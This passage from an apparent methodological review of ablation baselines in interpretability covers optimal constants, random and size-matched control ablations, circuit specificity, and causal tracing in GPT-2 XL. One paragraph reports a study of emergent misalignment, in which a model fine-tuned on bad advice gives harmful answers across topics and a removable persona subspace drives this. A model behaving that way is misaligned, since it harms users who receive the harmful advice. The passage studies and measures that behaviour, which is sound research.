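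The optimal constant in that example is either 1 or 5. "Optimal" here means only that the constant harms the model's performance least. Neither value is neutral, since each is the exact value for one of the inputs.

### Finding the constant

No general formula gives a* for a real network, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent:

1. Start with the component's mean output on the task.
2. Run the network on a small batch of inputs with the component fixed at this value, and measure the loss.
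3. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of the constant, and move each entry slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat with new batches.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For single components in GPT-2 small, they fitted a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for later positions. They did not ablate the padding token at the start, since it is the same for every input. They also left it intact in zero ablation, which probably makes their zero-ablation gaps smaller than those from zeroing every position.

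Gradient descent may miss the best constant and so overestimate the optimal gap. In the second toy example, the mean is at a peak in the loss. A search that starts exactly there may not move, while one that starts slightly to either side will find 1 or 5.

A cheaper approach is to approximate the loss. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which concerns pruning, estimates the damage from replacing an attention head with a constant by using the slope and curvature of the loss at the head's normal output. If the loss is the KL divergence from the unablated prediction, the slope there is zero. Minimising this kind of approximation for one entry of the output then gives a weighted average:

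a* ≈ sum of η(x)·a(x) ÷ sum of η(x)

Here η(x) is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises as the entry moves away from its normal value on input x. If a component is 9 for "Mary" and 11 for "John", and the loss has three times the curvature on "John" sentences, the estimate is 10.5 instead of 10. In the second toy example, however, the curvature is the same at 1 and 5, so the formula gives 3, the most harmful value in the range. The approximation uses only the loss near normal outputs, but the best constant may be far from many of them.

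### Results on the indirect object task

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks separately, and measured the gap in KL divergence.

| Baseline | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
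| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about two thirds of the gap under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the gap under zero ablation were avoidable. Most of each gap therefore does not measure the value of the component's information.

The rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the components by importance. Li and Janson compare against counterfactual ablation because they consider it the best earlier method for isolating the effect of deletion when a good pair of inputs exists. The high correlation for optimal ablation is encouraging, but counterfactual values can also give the network misleading information, so the comparison doesn't test optimal ablation against a known correct ranking.

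The optimal and counterfactual gaps were similar for the median component, but on average the counterfactual gap was more than eight times as large. Less typical components must account for most of that difference. Some of them may be heads that carry a strong signal for a particular name or position, because a value from another sentence can make such a head favour the wrong answer.

### Fitting constants for a whole circuit

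In a keep-only test, the best constant for one component depends on which other components the researcher ablates, so the researcher has to fit all the constants together. Refitting them for every candidate circuit would take too long. Li and Janson therefore developed uniform gradient sampling, a search method that chooses the connections and the constants at the same time.

The method gives each connection a probability of belonging to the circuit. During training, it sometimes keeps the connection's normal value, sometimes replaces it with the constant, and sometimes mixes the two in a random proportion. The mixtures show whether a little more of the normal value would reduce the loss. If the improvement is too small to justify a larger circuit, the probability falls.

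The circuits Li and Janson found with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the network's behaviour than earlier tests suggested.

Part of the improvement may come from the constants themselves, because fitting them can make up for something missing from the circuit as well as remove interference from the ablated components. Even with one constant per component, shared across positions, there are up to about 19,000 numbers to adjust.

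Later work has used the method to simplify models. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) prunes transformers with uniform gradient sampling and optimal ablation before translating them into RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Fitted constants are less of a concern here if they remain in the simplified program, because the program then contains everything it needs to run.

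### Choosing a baseline by its result

In the clinical simulations, planners who chose past trials by their results made the new treatment look better than it was. Optimal ablation also uses the outcome to choose the comparison, but this choice always makes the ablation look less harmful, so the direction of the effect is known.

Optimal ablation is a cautious choice in a knockout test. If even the best constant leaves a large gap, the researcher has good evidence that the network needed the component to vary with the input. In a keep-only test, it is lenient, because ablating the other components does less damage, which makes the circuit look more complete.

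The constant can also overfit the inputs used to estimate it. If a researcher estimates the constant from ten inputs in the first toy example, the gap will average 0.9 on those inputs and 1.1 on new ones. The difference could be much larger when researchers fit thousands of numbers to a few hundred prompts, so they should fit the constants on one set of inputs and measure the gap on another.

The proof also implies that optimal ablation misses every component that mean ablation misses, since the optimal gap is never larger than the mean gap. These include components that do the same necessary thing on every input.

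A low gap shows what the network can do with a well-chosen constant, which may differ from what it normally does. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation could activate mechanisms the network doesn't usually use for the task. They think a network is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because that would waste capacity. But the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a counterexample on this task. Other pruning methods also provide evidence that a circuit with low loss can be wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues on weight-sparse models and presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the models' true computations.

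### Spoofing that no constant can remove

Sometimes every available constant is misleading. Suppose a network assigns 99% probability to "Mary" when a component's value is below 10 and 99% to "John" otherwise, and the two cases are equally common. If the ablated network could assign 50% to each name, the average KL divergence would be 0.64. But replacing the component with any constant makes the network assign 99% to the same name every time, which raises the average to 2.25. About 1.6 of the optimal gap is therefore due to spoofing.

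Researchers could avoid this by training the network with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero during training. The network then learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Li and Janson point out that training with dropout produces a different network from the one researchers set out to explain. Dropout also encourages many components to duplicate each other's computations, which makes the network harder to break down into separate parts.

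A single constant can also have different effects on different inputs. Suppose a component's value is 9 for "Mary" and 11 for "John" in one kind of sentence, but 12 and 14 in another. With squared error and a linear output, the best constant for all four is 11.5. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale λ on which 1 is the normal signal and −1 is the opposite answer's signal. On this scale, 11.5 is −1.5 for the first "Mary" sentence, where the ablation reverses the signal, and +1.5 for the second, where it strengthens the signal.

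Other components may then respond by different amounts. Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 directions in later layers of four models. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to λ within the range −1 to 1. Of these, 52 worked against the original signal, so when an ablation weakened that signal, they offset part of the damage. The study considered zero, mean and resample ablation, but the same problem applies to a fitted constant. A small optimal gap may therefore partly reflect this offsetting.

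### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Mueller and colleagues tested optimal ablation in their benchmark as a way of finding circuits, but they scored the circuits with counterfactual values. Overall, optimal constants did about as well as means and worse than counterfactual values. They did better than means on multiple-choice questions with Qwen-2.5, where the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.11 with optimal constants, 0.21 with means and 0.07 with counterfactual values.

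This is weak evidence against the original method because Mueller and colleagues saved computation by learning the constants before searching for a circuit, instead of fitting both together. They also note that finding optimal constants takes too long on larger models, which may be one reason the method remains uncommon. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation as an alternative, but uses zero ablation for its main experiments and mean ablation to check them.

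*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* gives a more informative test because it fits all the constants for a circuit together, uses separate prompts to decide when to stop, and scores the circuit on a third set. It also asks whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the full model. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher score than the right one on about 0.9% of indirect object prompts. These are the results for the 26-head circuit:

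| Baseline | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample, from a sentence with three different names | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

With optimal constants, the circuit nearly always reproduced the model's correct choices but only a tenth of its errors. The fitting process minimises the average KL divergence, and the model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 fitting prompts, so preserving those errors did little to lower the average. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, though. In a second task, a small model predicts the next argument name in Python documentation and errs on about a third of the prompts. Optimal ablation reproduced more of these errors than mean ablation did for two circuits and fewer for two others.

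The resample figure of 40.6% doesn't necessarily mean that resampling reveals the cause of the errors. Resampling also made the circuit disagree with the model much more often when the model was right. When the choice is between two names, any disturbance that produces more wrong answers will match some of the model's mistakes by chance.

Mean ablation also has the higher faithfulness score here, although optimal ablation gives the lowest possible loss in theory. These results are compatible because the optimal constants minimise KL divergence, while faithfulness uses the logit difference. Each baseline also has its own zero point on the faithfulness scale. A constant is optimal only for the metric and inputs used to choose it.

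Other researchers do the opposite and look for the most harmful ablation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into many parts and estimates how much each matters on a given input. If a part is estimated not to matter, scaling it by any number from 0 to 1 should barely change the model's output. The researchers can't test every combination of scalings, so they try random ones and use gradient ascent to search for those that raise the loss most.

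Searching for the worst-case combination of ablations can expose errors that a single complete ablation misses. Suppose two parts outside a circuit change the logit difference by +5 and −5. Removing both leaves it unchanged, so the circuit passes, but removing only one shifts it by 5. A worst-case search would find this, but it needs some limits. If the combination could vary between inputs, the search might break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise. Requiring the same combination across a batch makes that harder.

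## Control ablations run alongside the main one

Even the least harmful replacement value changes the residual stream, and any change of that size at that place may lower the network's accuracy. Suppose mean-ablating a block lowers accuracy by two points. If a meaningless change of the same size at the same place also lowers it by two points, the result shows that the network is sensitive to changes there but gives little evidence about what the block computes.

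Using realistic replacement values doesn't solve this problem. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia resample-ablated each of twelve blocks in an image-recognition network. This did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven blocks and significantly less for none, probably because a resampled value usually differs more from the current output than the mean does.

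A control ablation estimates how much damage comes from the disturbance alone. Researchers have to decide which properties it should share with the main ablation, as surgical researchers do when they design a sham operation.

### A sham operation on the knee

Many patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report less pain after arthroscopy, in which a surgeon works inside the joint through small cuts. The surgeon may wash out the joint (lavage) and may also remove damaged tissue (débridement). *Placebo in Surgical Research* (Hostiuc, Rentea and colleagues, 2016) reports that surgeons were doing about 650,000 of these operations a year, at roughly $5,000 each. But nobody knew how the operation relieved pain.

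Moseley and colleagues tested it in *A controlled trial of arthroscopic surgery for osteoarthritis of the knee* (2002). They randomly assigned 180 patients to lavage, débridement or a sham operation, in which the surgeon cut the skin and acted out a débridement without inserting the arthroscope. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew which operation each patient had received. These are the average pain scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is worse:

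| Time after surgery | Sham | Lavage | Débridement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 48.9 | 54.8 | 51.7 |
| Two years | 51.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 |

Neither real operation did better than the sham at any point, and the confidence intervals excluded any difference large enough to matter to patients. *Developing a placebo-controlled trial in surgery* reports that all three groups improved. Without a sham group, researchers might have credited the surgery with the improvement.

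The sham was convincing. Hostiuc and colleagues report that 86.2% of the sham patients later guessed that they had had the real operation, compared with 86.8% of the surgical patients. *How do pilot and feasibility studies inform randomised placebo-controlled trials in surgery?* describes an earlier pilot with ten patients, in which the surgeon asked for instruments, moved the knee about and splashed salt water during the sham. The match was imperfect because, for safety, the pilot's sham patients had sedation and a local anaesthetic, while the others had a general anaesthetic and a breathing tube.

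One surgeon at one centre did all the operations in the main trial, so other researchers questioned how widely the result applied. Within the trial, however, the sham group's results were good evidence that skin incisions and patients' expectation of getting better produced as much improvement as the full operation.

### Random components from the same layers

The simplest control ablation disables other components chosen at random. Huang tested this on GPT-2 small with a copying task, in which the model reads four unrelated words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang zero-ablated each of the 144 attention heads in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell.

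Huang used 100 prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to measure those effects again. Heads often rank highest partly by luck, so the first measurement would exaggerate their importance. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets were nearly the same (correlation 0.974), so luck had little influence here.

There were two kinds of random control, with 1,000 draws of each. One ablated five random heads from anywhere in the network. The other replaced each chosen head with another random head from the same layer, because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, and ablating early heads might do more damage in general.

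| Heads | Average fall in log-probability (nats) | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A fall of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. No random draw of either kind had as large an effect. The p-value is:

p = (k + 1) ÷ (B + 1)

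Here B is the number of draws and k is the number that did at least as much damage as the chosen heads. With k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is about 0.001.

These figures are averages of single-head effects, and Huang never disabled five heads together. The controls therefore needed almost no extra computation, because Huang could calculate all 2,000 from the same 144 measurements. But the experiment can't detect heads that compensate for each other's loss.

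The heads clearly matter more for copying than most other heads do, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. To check this, Huang subtracted their effect on an addition task from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats (p = 0.078), compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having decided beforehand to report the result whatever it was. The difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

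The evidence that these heads specialise in copying is therefore weak for GPT-2 small and much stronger for DistilGPT2. Addition is also a poor comparison task. Neither model got a single answer right even without ablation, so an ablation can lower the probability of the correct sum without damaging any ability to add.

### A coding error that controls can miss

Random controls help less when the code is wrong, as in the implementation Huang found, which ablated a mixture of heads instead of one. Its hook, a small function that intercepts values as the network runs, should have been on the input to the layer's shared projection, where each head still has its own block of numbers.

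On DistilGPT2, as on GPT-2 small, the faulty and correct versions shared none of their top five heads, and the correlation between their effects was 0.001. On GPT-2 small, their effects differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than the average effect of a random head.

Comparing the chosen "heads" with random ones would probably not have exposed the error, because the same faulty hook would have ablated both groups. Some slices of the mixed output matter more than others, so ablating the top five could easily have had a larger effect than ablating random ones. Huang instead tested the code directly on a small network. The tests check that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

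### Matching type, influence and activity

A circuit may contain both attention heads and MLP blocks, so a random control should usually have the same mixture. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. A random set of the same size would contain hardly any MLP blocks. If whole blocks do more than single heads, almost any circuit would beat such a control. Li and Subramani therefore matched the number of each component type when they drew random sets from outside the circuit.

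A random set with the right types and layers may still contain mostly components with little influence on the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, added a stricter control to address this. They studied how Gemma-2-2B completes prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the MLP blocks with more interpretable features, and grouped its features by concept.

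To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They tried this on 2,450 pairs of states:

| Features changed | Answer switched to the intended capital |
|---|---|
| The features labelled with the two states' concepts | 72.8% |
| Random features, with the same number in each layer | 0.7% |
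| The most influential features, with similar total influence | 4.2% |

The third row is the more informative control. It makes it unlikely that the labelled features worked only because they strongly influenced the output. The experiment both amplifies and suppresses features, so it tests whether the labels are useful for steering the model, not whether the model needs those features.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a third kind of matching. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two small Pythia language models and selected 600 features that were active unusually often just before a particular token. This suggests that a feature helps predict that token, but the two might only occur together, so they subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and checked whether the loss rose significantly more on that token than elsewhere.

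Of the 405 features that could be tested, 45% passed. Only 0.5% passed in a comparison group of features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but were associated with different tokens. A feature's activity before a token is therefore evidence that the feature affects the prediction of that token, but ablation did not confirm an effect for most of the 405.

The 0.5% figure may overstate the contrast. The control features had similar activity over the whole text, but they were probably inactive at many of the places where the tested token came next, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would match activity at those places, so that both ablations disturbed the relevant predictions by similar amounts.

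The researchers also checked whether the test could detect effects they had good reason to expect. They calculated directions in the residual stream that should directly affect a token's score and removed those instead. In the smaller model, the test detected the effects of 90% of these directions, so low sensitivity probably doesn't fully explain the 40% pass rate for that model's features. In the larger model, removing the directions often had the wrong effect, so this check could not validate the test there.

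### Another task's circuit

Comparisons with random components can show that a circuit is important, but it may be important for almost everything the network does. To find out, Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits for other tasks. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and two sets of school science questions. For each task they calculated:

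specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

A gap of zero means that, on average, the other circuits do as much damage to the task as its own circuit does. Li and Subramani found the circuits with two fast approximations to activation patching, called EAP-IG and RelP. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

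| Parts of the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For five of the six tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and blocks clearly did more damage than ablating the random set. The cross-task control shows that these circuits are hardly specific to their tasks, but a researcher who had used only the random control might have concluded that each circuit was the mechanism for its task.

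Overlap between the circuits explains most of this. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads attended nearly eight times as much to the start of the text as to the prompt.

Heads like that may mainly supply a constant, and zeroing it could damage every task. But Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, which preserves the constant, so its loss is unlikely to be the main explanation. More plausibly, the models do use the same blocks for many tasks.

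Circuits made of single neurons overlapped very little, except those for the two sets of science questions. They were also much more specific, except on indirect object identification, where ablating the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy. However, they were much less consistent. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the parts that recurred in at least half of the task's examples. These parts typically made up 78–89% of the circuit for a single example when the parts were heads or blocks, but only about 4% when they were neurons.

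They also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so the method can find specialised components. For the other five tasks, ablating the supposedly specialised components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

If both ablations reduce a model to guessing, the specificity gap will be close to zero even if one did far more damage. A continuous metric would help to rule this out. The gap also depends on the comparison task. Two tasks that both involve copying a name should share some components, so a small gap between them would not be evidence against either circuit.

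### The same disturbance with its content scrambled

Random components and other circuits disturb the network in different places or by different amounts from the main ablation. A size-matched null keeps both the same. Kousar and Zia made one as follows:

1. Calculate the change that mean ablation would make to a block's output, Δ = mean output − normal output.
2. Shuffle the entries of Δ into a random order, and use the same order for every image and every position.
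3. Leave the block's normal output in place and add the shuffled Δ to the residual stream.
4. Measure the accuracy, repeat with other random orders, and compare the average with the accuracy under mean ablation.

If Δ is (3, 0, −4), one shuffled version is (−4, 3, 0). Both have a length of 5, but only the original removes what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy with the shuffled change minus the accuracy under mean ablation. A positive value means losing the block's content reduced accuracy more than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size.

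Kousar and Zia tested this on MambaVision, which combines attention with Mamba blocks that process a sequence by updating a running summary. They used all 50,000 images in a standard validation set and ten random orders for each block. In the smallest version of the model, mean-ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The average content effect was −0.016 points, so the shuffled changes lowered accuracy by almost the same amount.

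A nonsignificant difference might only mean the experiment was too noisy, so Kousar and Zia used an equivalence test. After a pilot and before the main runs, they decided to treat any average effect within 0.10 points of zero as negligible. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.044 to +0.016, well inside that margin.

They also had to show that the method could detect content effects at all. For this they used two image-recognition networks that have attention but no Mamba blocks:

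| Network | Average damage from ablating one block | Blocks where mean ablation was significantly worse | Blocks where the null was significantly worse | Largest excess damage from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.19 points |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1.0 points |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4.2 points |

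The method found content effects in the other two networks. But if ablating a block does only 0.34 points of damage, its content effect can't be 4 points, so the 0.10-point margin was much easier for MambaVision to meet. Kousar and Zia therefore also compared the typical content effect with the typical damage, on a scale where 0 means the nulls reproduce all the damage and 1 means the content effect is as large as the damage. The result was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. In proportion to the damage, content mattered about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T.

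The average over blocks can also be misleading. In DeiT-Small, individual layers had very large effects, but the average was only −0.108 points because positive and negative effects partly cancelled out. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence that content doesn't matter in any particular block.

Shuffling can move a large number into an entry that is normally close to zero, and later layers may be very sensitive to that. This could explain why shuffled changes can do more damage than a real ablation. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled changes caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the real ablation. To check for this problem, Kousar and Zia made a second null that keeps the numbers in place and flips the signs of about half of them at random. For MambaVision-T, it gave nearly the same result as shuffling, with an average content effect of −0.005. However, it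 is a weaker control because about half of the entries still match the real ablation.

The effect of a disturbance depended heavily on its location. Two blocks in MambaVision-T received changes of about the same size relative to the residual stream, but one change reduced performance by 0.58 points and the other by 0.08. The network was more sensitive to changes at the attention blocks. Without the nulls, a researcher might have concluded that attention contributes more than Mamba does. Attention blocks always come after Mamba blocks within a stage of this network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from that of position.

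### Self-repair

Single ablations can also underestimate a component's importance because of self-repair, in which later components partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example. Suppose a head normally adds 4 to the logit difference, and a backup adds 3 only when that head's signal is missing. The ablation gaps are then:

- Ablating the main head: 1
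- Ablating the backup: 0
- Ablating both: 4

The single effects sum to 1, but the joint effect is 4. A control can't correct the measurement of the main head's single effect, because that effect really is small. A control could even make the head look less important than noise if later components compensate for the missing signal but not for an arbitrary disturbance.

Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type together and compared the damage with the summed damage from removing each block alone. Across three sizes of MambaVision, the joint damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times that sum. In the smallest version, removing the six attention blocks one at a time caused drops totaling about 3 points, while removing them together caused a drop of 20.6 points.

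Large disturbances might compound in this way whatever their content, so they also ran size-matched nulls for whole groups. The choice of shuffle affects the size of the total disturbance in these nulls. If several blocks normally push the stream in similar directions, their changes add up when a researcher ablates them together. Shuffling each block's change differently removes this alignment, so the total is often smaller. Using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage preserves the alignment.

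| MambaVision-T blocks removed together | Mean ablation, relative to the sum of single effects | Null with a shared shuffle, relative to the sum of its single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 3.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Six attention blocks | 7.0 times | 2.5 times |

The aligned nulls compounded too, but much less, so most of the extra damage depended on what the blocks contribute. But when Kousar and Zia tested the four pairs of attention blocks with the strongest interactions, only one compounded significantly more than its aligned null. With separate shuffles, the nulls had hardly compounded at all, which would have made the blocks in all four pairs look as if they were compensating for each other.

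The group results fit self-repair, but they don't prove it. If several blocks supply the same evidence, the network can lose any one of them and still get the answer right, even if no other block changes what it does. Accuracy also exaggerates this pattern because it is a threshold metric. To confirm self-repair, researchers would need to show that later components change their output in a way that restores the answer.

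### One random draw is not a distribution

A single control can be very unrepresentative. For the first block of Swin-T, one random shuffle gave a content effect of +1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was +0.32. In the largest MambaVision, three blocks seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but none of these effects was significant with ten.

More random draws help less when a few components are critical. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared removing the six full-attention layers from the 24-layer Qwen3.5-0.8B with removing six random layers. Perplexity was 7.6 for the intact model, 625 without the attention layers, and 41,154 on average over five random draws, which makes removing the attention layers look comparatively harmless.

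However, one of those draws included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so removing the attention layers was worse than a typical random removal. The conclusion depends on whether the comparison uses the average or the typical draw. A random set of six layers has a 25% chance of including the first one, so about a quarter of experiments with five draws would miss it. Their random average would probably be in the hundreds instead of the tens of thousands.

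Borobia and colleagues also measured accuracy on five benchmarks. The two kinds of removal gave almost the same accuracy (21.0% and 20.6%), compared with about 48% for the intact model. Both had reduced the model to roughly chance on several benchmarks, so accuracy could no longer distinguish between them.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, had a similar problem with neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for writing code. For each of 16 elements of Python, such as "try" statements, Wilam zeroed the 5% of neurons that responded to it most strongly. By the end of the model's training, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size. But a few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily, and the standard deviation kept growing as Wilam drew more sets. Reporting the effect in standard deviations would have been meaningless,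 because the result would have depended on how many sets Wilam drew.

Wilam instead compared each element's effect with that of the average random set, and 14 of the 16 were larger. A separate test ranked each element's effect against 320 random sets, and eight exceeded all of them. Ranks are much less sensitive to extreme draws, but they are useful only with enough draws. The smallest possible p-value with 320 sets is 1/321, or 0.00312. Correcting for 16 tests at the usual 5% level requires at least one p-value of 0.003125 or less, so 320 sets are only just enough. With 200 sets, no element could have passed, however large its effect.

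### Random directions that the network hardly uses

Random controls are especially easy to beat when researchers ablate a subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a model that gives harmful answers on many topics after training on bad advice in one area. Removing one subspace from the stream throughout that training reduced the share of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension at the same layers reduced it only to 27.5%.

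This comparison isn't decisive, because the two subspaces may carry very different amounts of the network's activity. The model's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, and a random direction contains on average only about 0.02% of a vector's squared length. Removing a few such directions hardly disturbs the network, so the control can't rule out that removing any heavily used subspace would have had the same effect. Nadaf acknowledges that the control didn't match the studied subspace's share of the activity. The control was also a single random draw. A stronger control would use several random subspaces that each carry about as much activity as the one under study.

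Nadaf's reverse experiment has a better control in this respect. Adding the subspace to the original model, without training on bad advice, raised the share of harmful answers to as much as 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no harmful answers, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result. But matching the length doesn't guarantee an equal effect on the later layers, because they may be much less sensitive to a random direction than to one they normally use.

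## Published claims that changed with the baseline

Even when a control matches the size of a disturbance, researchers must still choose a replacement value, and that choice alone has changed some well-known results. When a result changes, the original may be an artefact of the baseline, as when zeroing massive activations made them appear to carry vital information about the text. It may also be overstated, with only part of the claim holding under other baselines. Or the new baseline may have changed the question, in which case both results can be correct.

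Changing the baseline changed the results in three well-documented cases, which concern where a language model recalls facts, how complete the indirect object circuit is, and which connections a small compiled network needs. These cases drew attention because of the change, so they don't show how common the problem is. Other claims hold under a second baseline. For example, Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks fail specificity tests under both zero and mean ablation.

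### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, predicts "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find the components that supply such answers. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the prompt and save its internal values.
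2. Run it again with random noise added to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), which usually makes the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one component's saved value at one token.

The contribution of the restored component is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(correct answer with noise and the component restored) − P(correct answer with noise)

This is the denoising direction of activation patching. The noise acts as the baseline because it sets the values of everything the researcher doesn't restore. Meng and colleagues used Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors.

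Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single MLP block generally made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring blocks at once. This raised the probability most, by 6.6 percentage points, when the blocks were centred on layer 17 at the last token of the subject. Restoring attention layers at that token raised it by only 1.6 points. They hypothesised that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the facts to the end of the prompt.

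Meng and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the kind of noise. They tried uniform noise, matched the noise to the mean and covariance of real token vectors, and also corrupted the token after the subject. The pattern stayed much the same. Much weaker noise hardly changed the answers, which left little effect to trace. But all of these tests used noise, so they couldn't show what would happen if the network received a different real subject.

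### A real subject instead of noise

Zhang and Nanda ran that test on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. In one version they added noise to the subject, and in the other they replaced it with the paired prompt's subject. They then restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at the subject's last token.

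The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak no longer stood out with a real subject, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The peak was also more pronounced with noise in GPT-2 large, a smaller model.

Restoring several blocks together also makes the peak look sharper. In the noise version, restoring three, five and ten blocks together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the blocks' separate effects. The blocks may do something together that none can do alone, or the restored window may stop corrupted information from passing through it. Either way, a peak for a window of ten blocks is evidence about the ten together and provides little evidence about the layer at the centre.

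The claim about the subject's last token held up better. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last token and divided the total by that for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption of the subject | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Another real subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

On both metrics, the last token had a larger advantage with the real subject than with noise. But when measured by logit difference, the advantage was small with the real subject and disappeared with noise.

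Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated, and noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacing the numbers with other numbers concentrated the effects up to four times as sharply as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Researchers therefore can't correct old results by shrinking every peak found with noise by a standard factor.

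The two methods may also measure partly different things. Exchanging two landmarks preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, while heavy noise can remove it. If the middle MLP blocks help the network identify what kind of thing the subject is, noise would reveal that contribution and the exchange would miss it. This could explain some of the gap, but there is also evidence that noise disrupts the network in ways that have little to do with missing information.

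### A head that noise marked as harmful

That evidence comes from the indirect object task. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either with noise or by swapping in the other name, and then restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

With noise, one first-layer head, 0.10, appeared harmful on both probability and KL divergence, meaning that restoring its normal output made the prediction worse. Its effect on logit difference was also negative, but smaller. With a swapped name, the head did not appear harmful on any metric.

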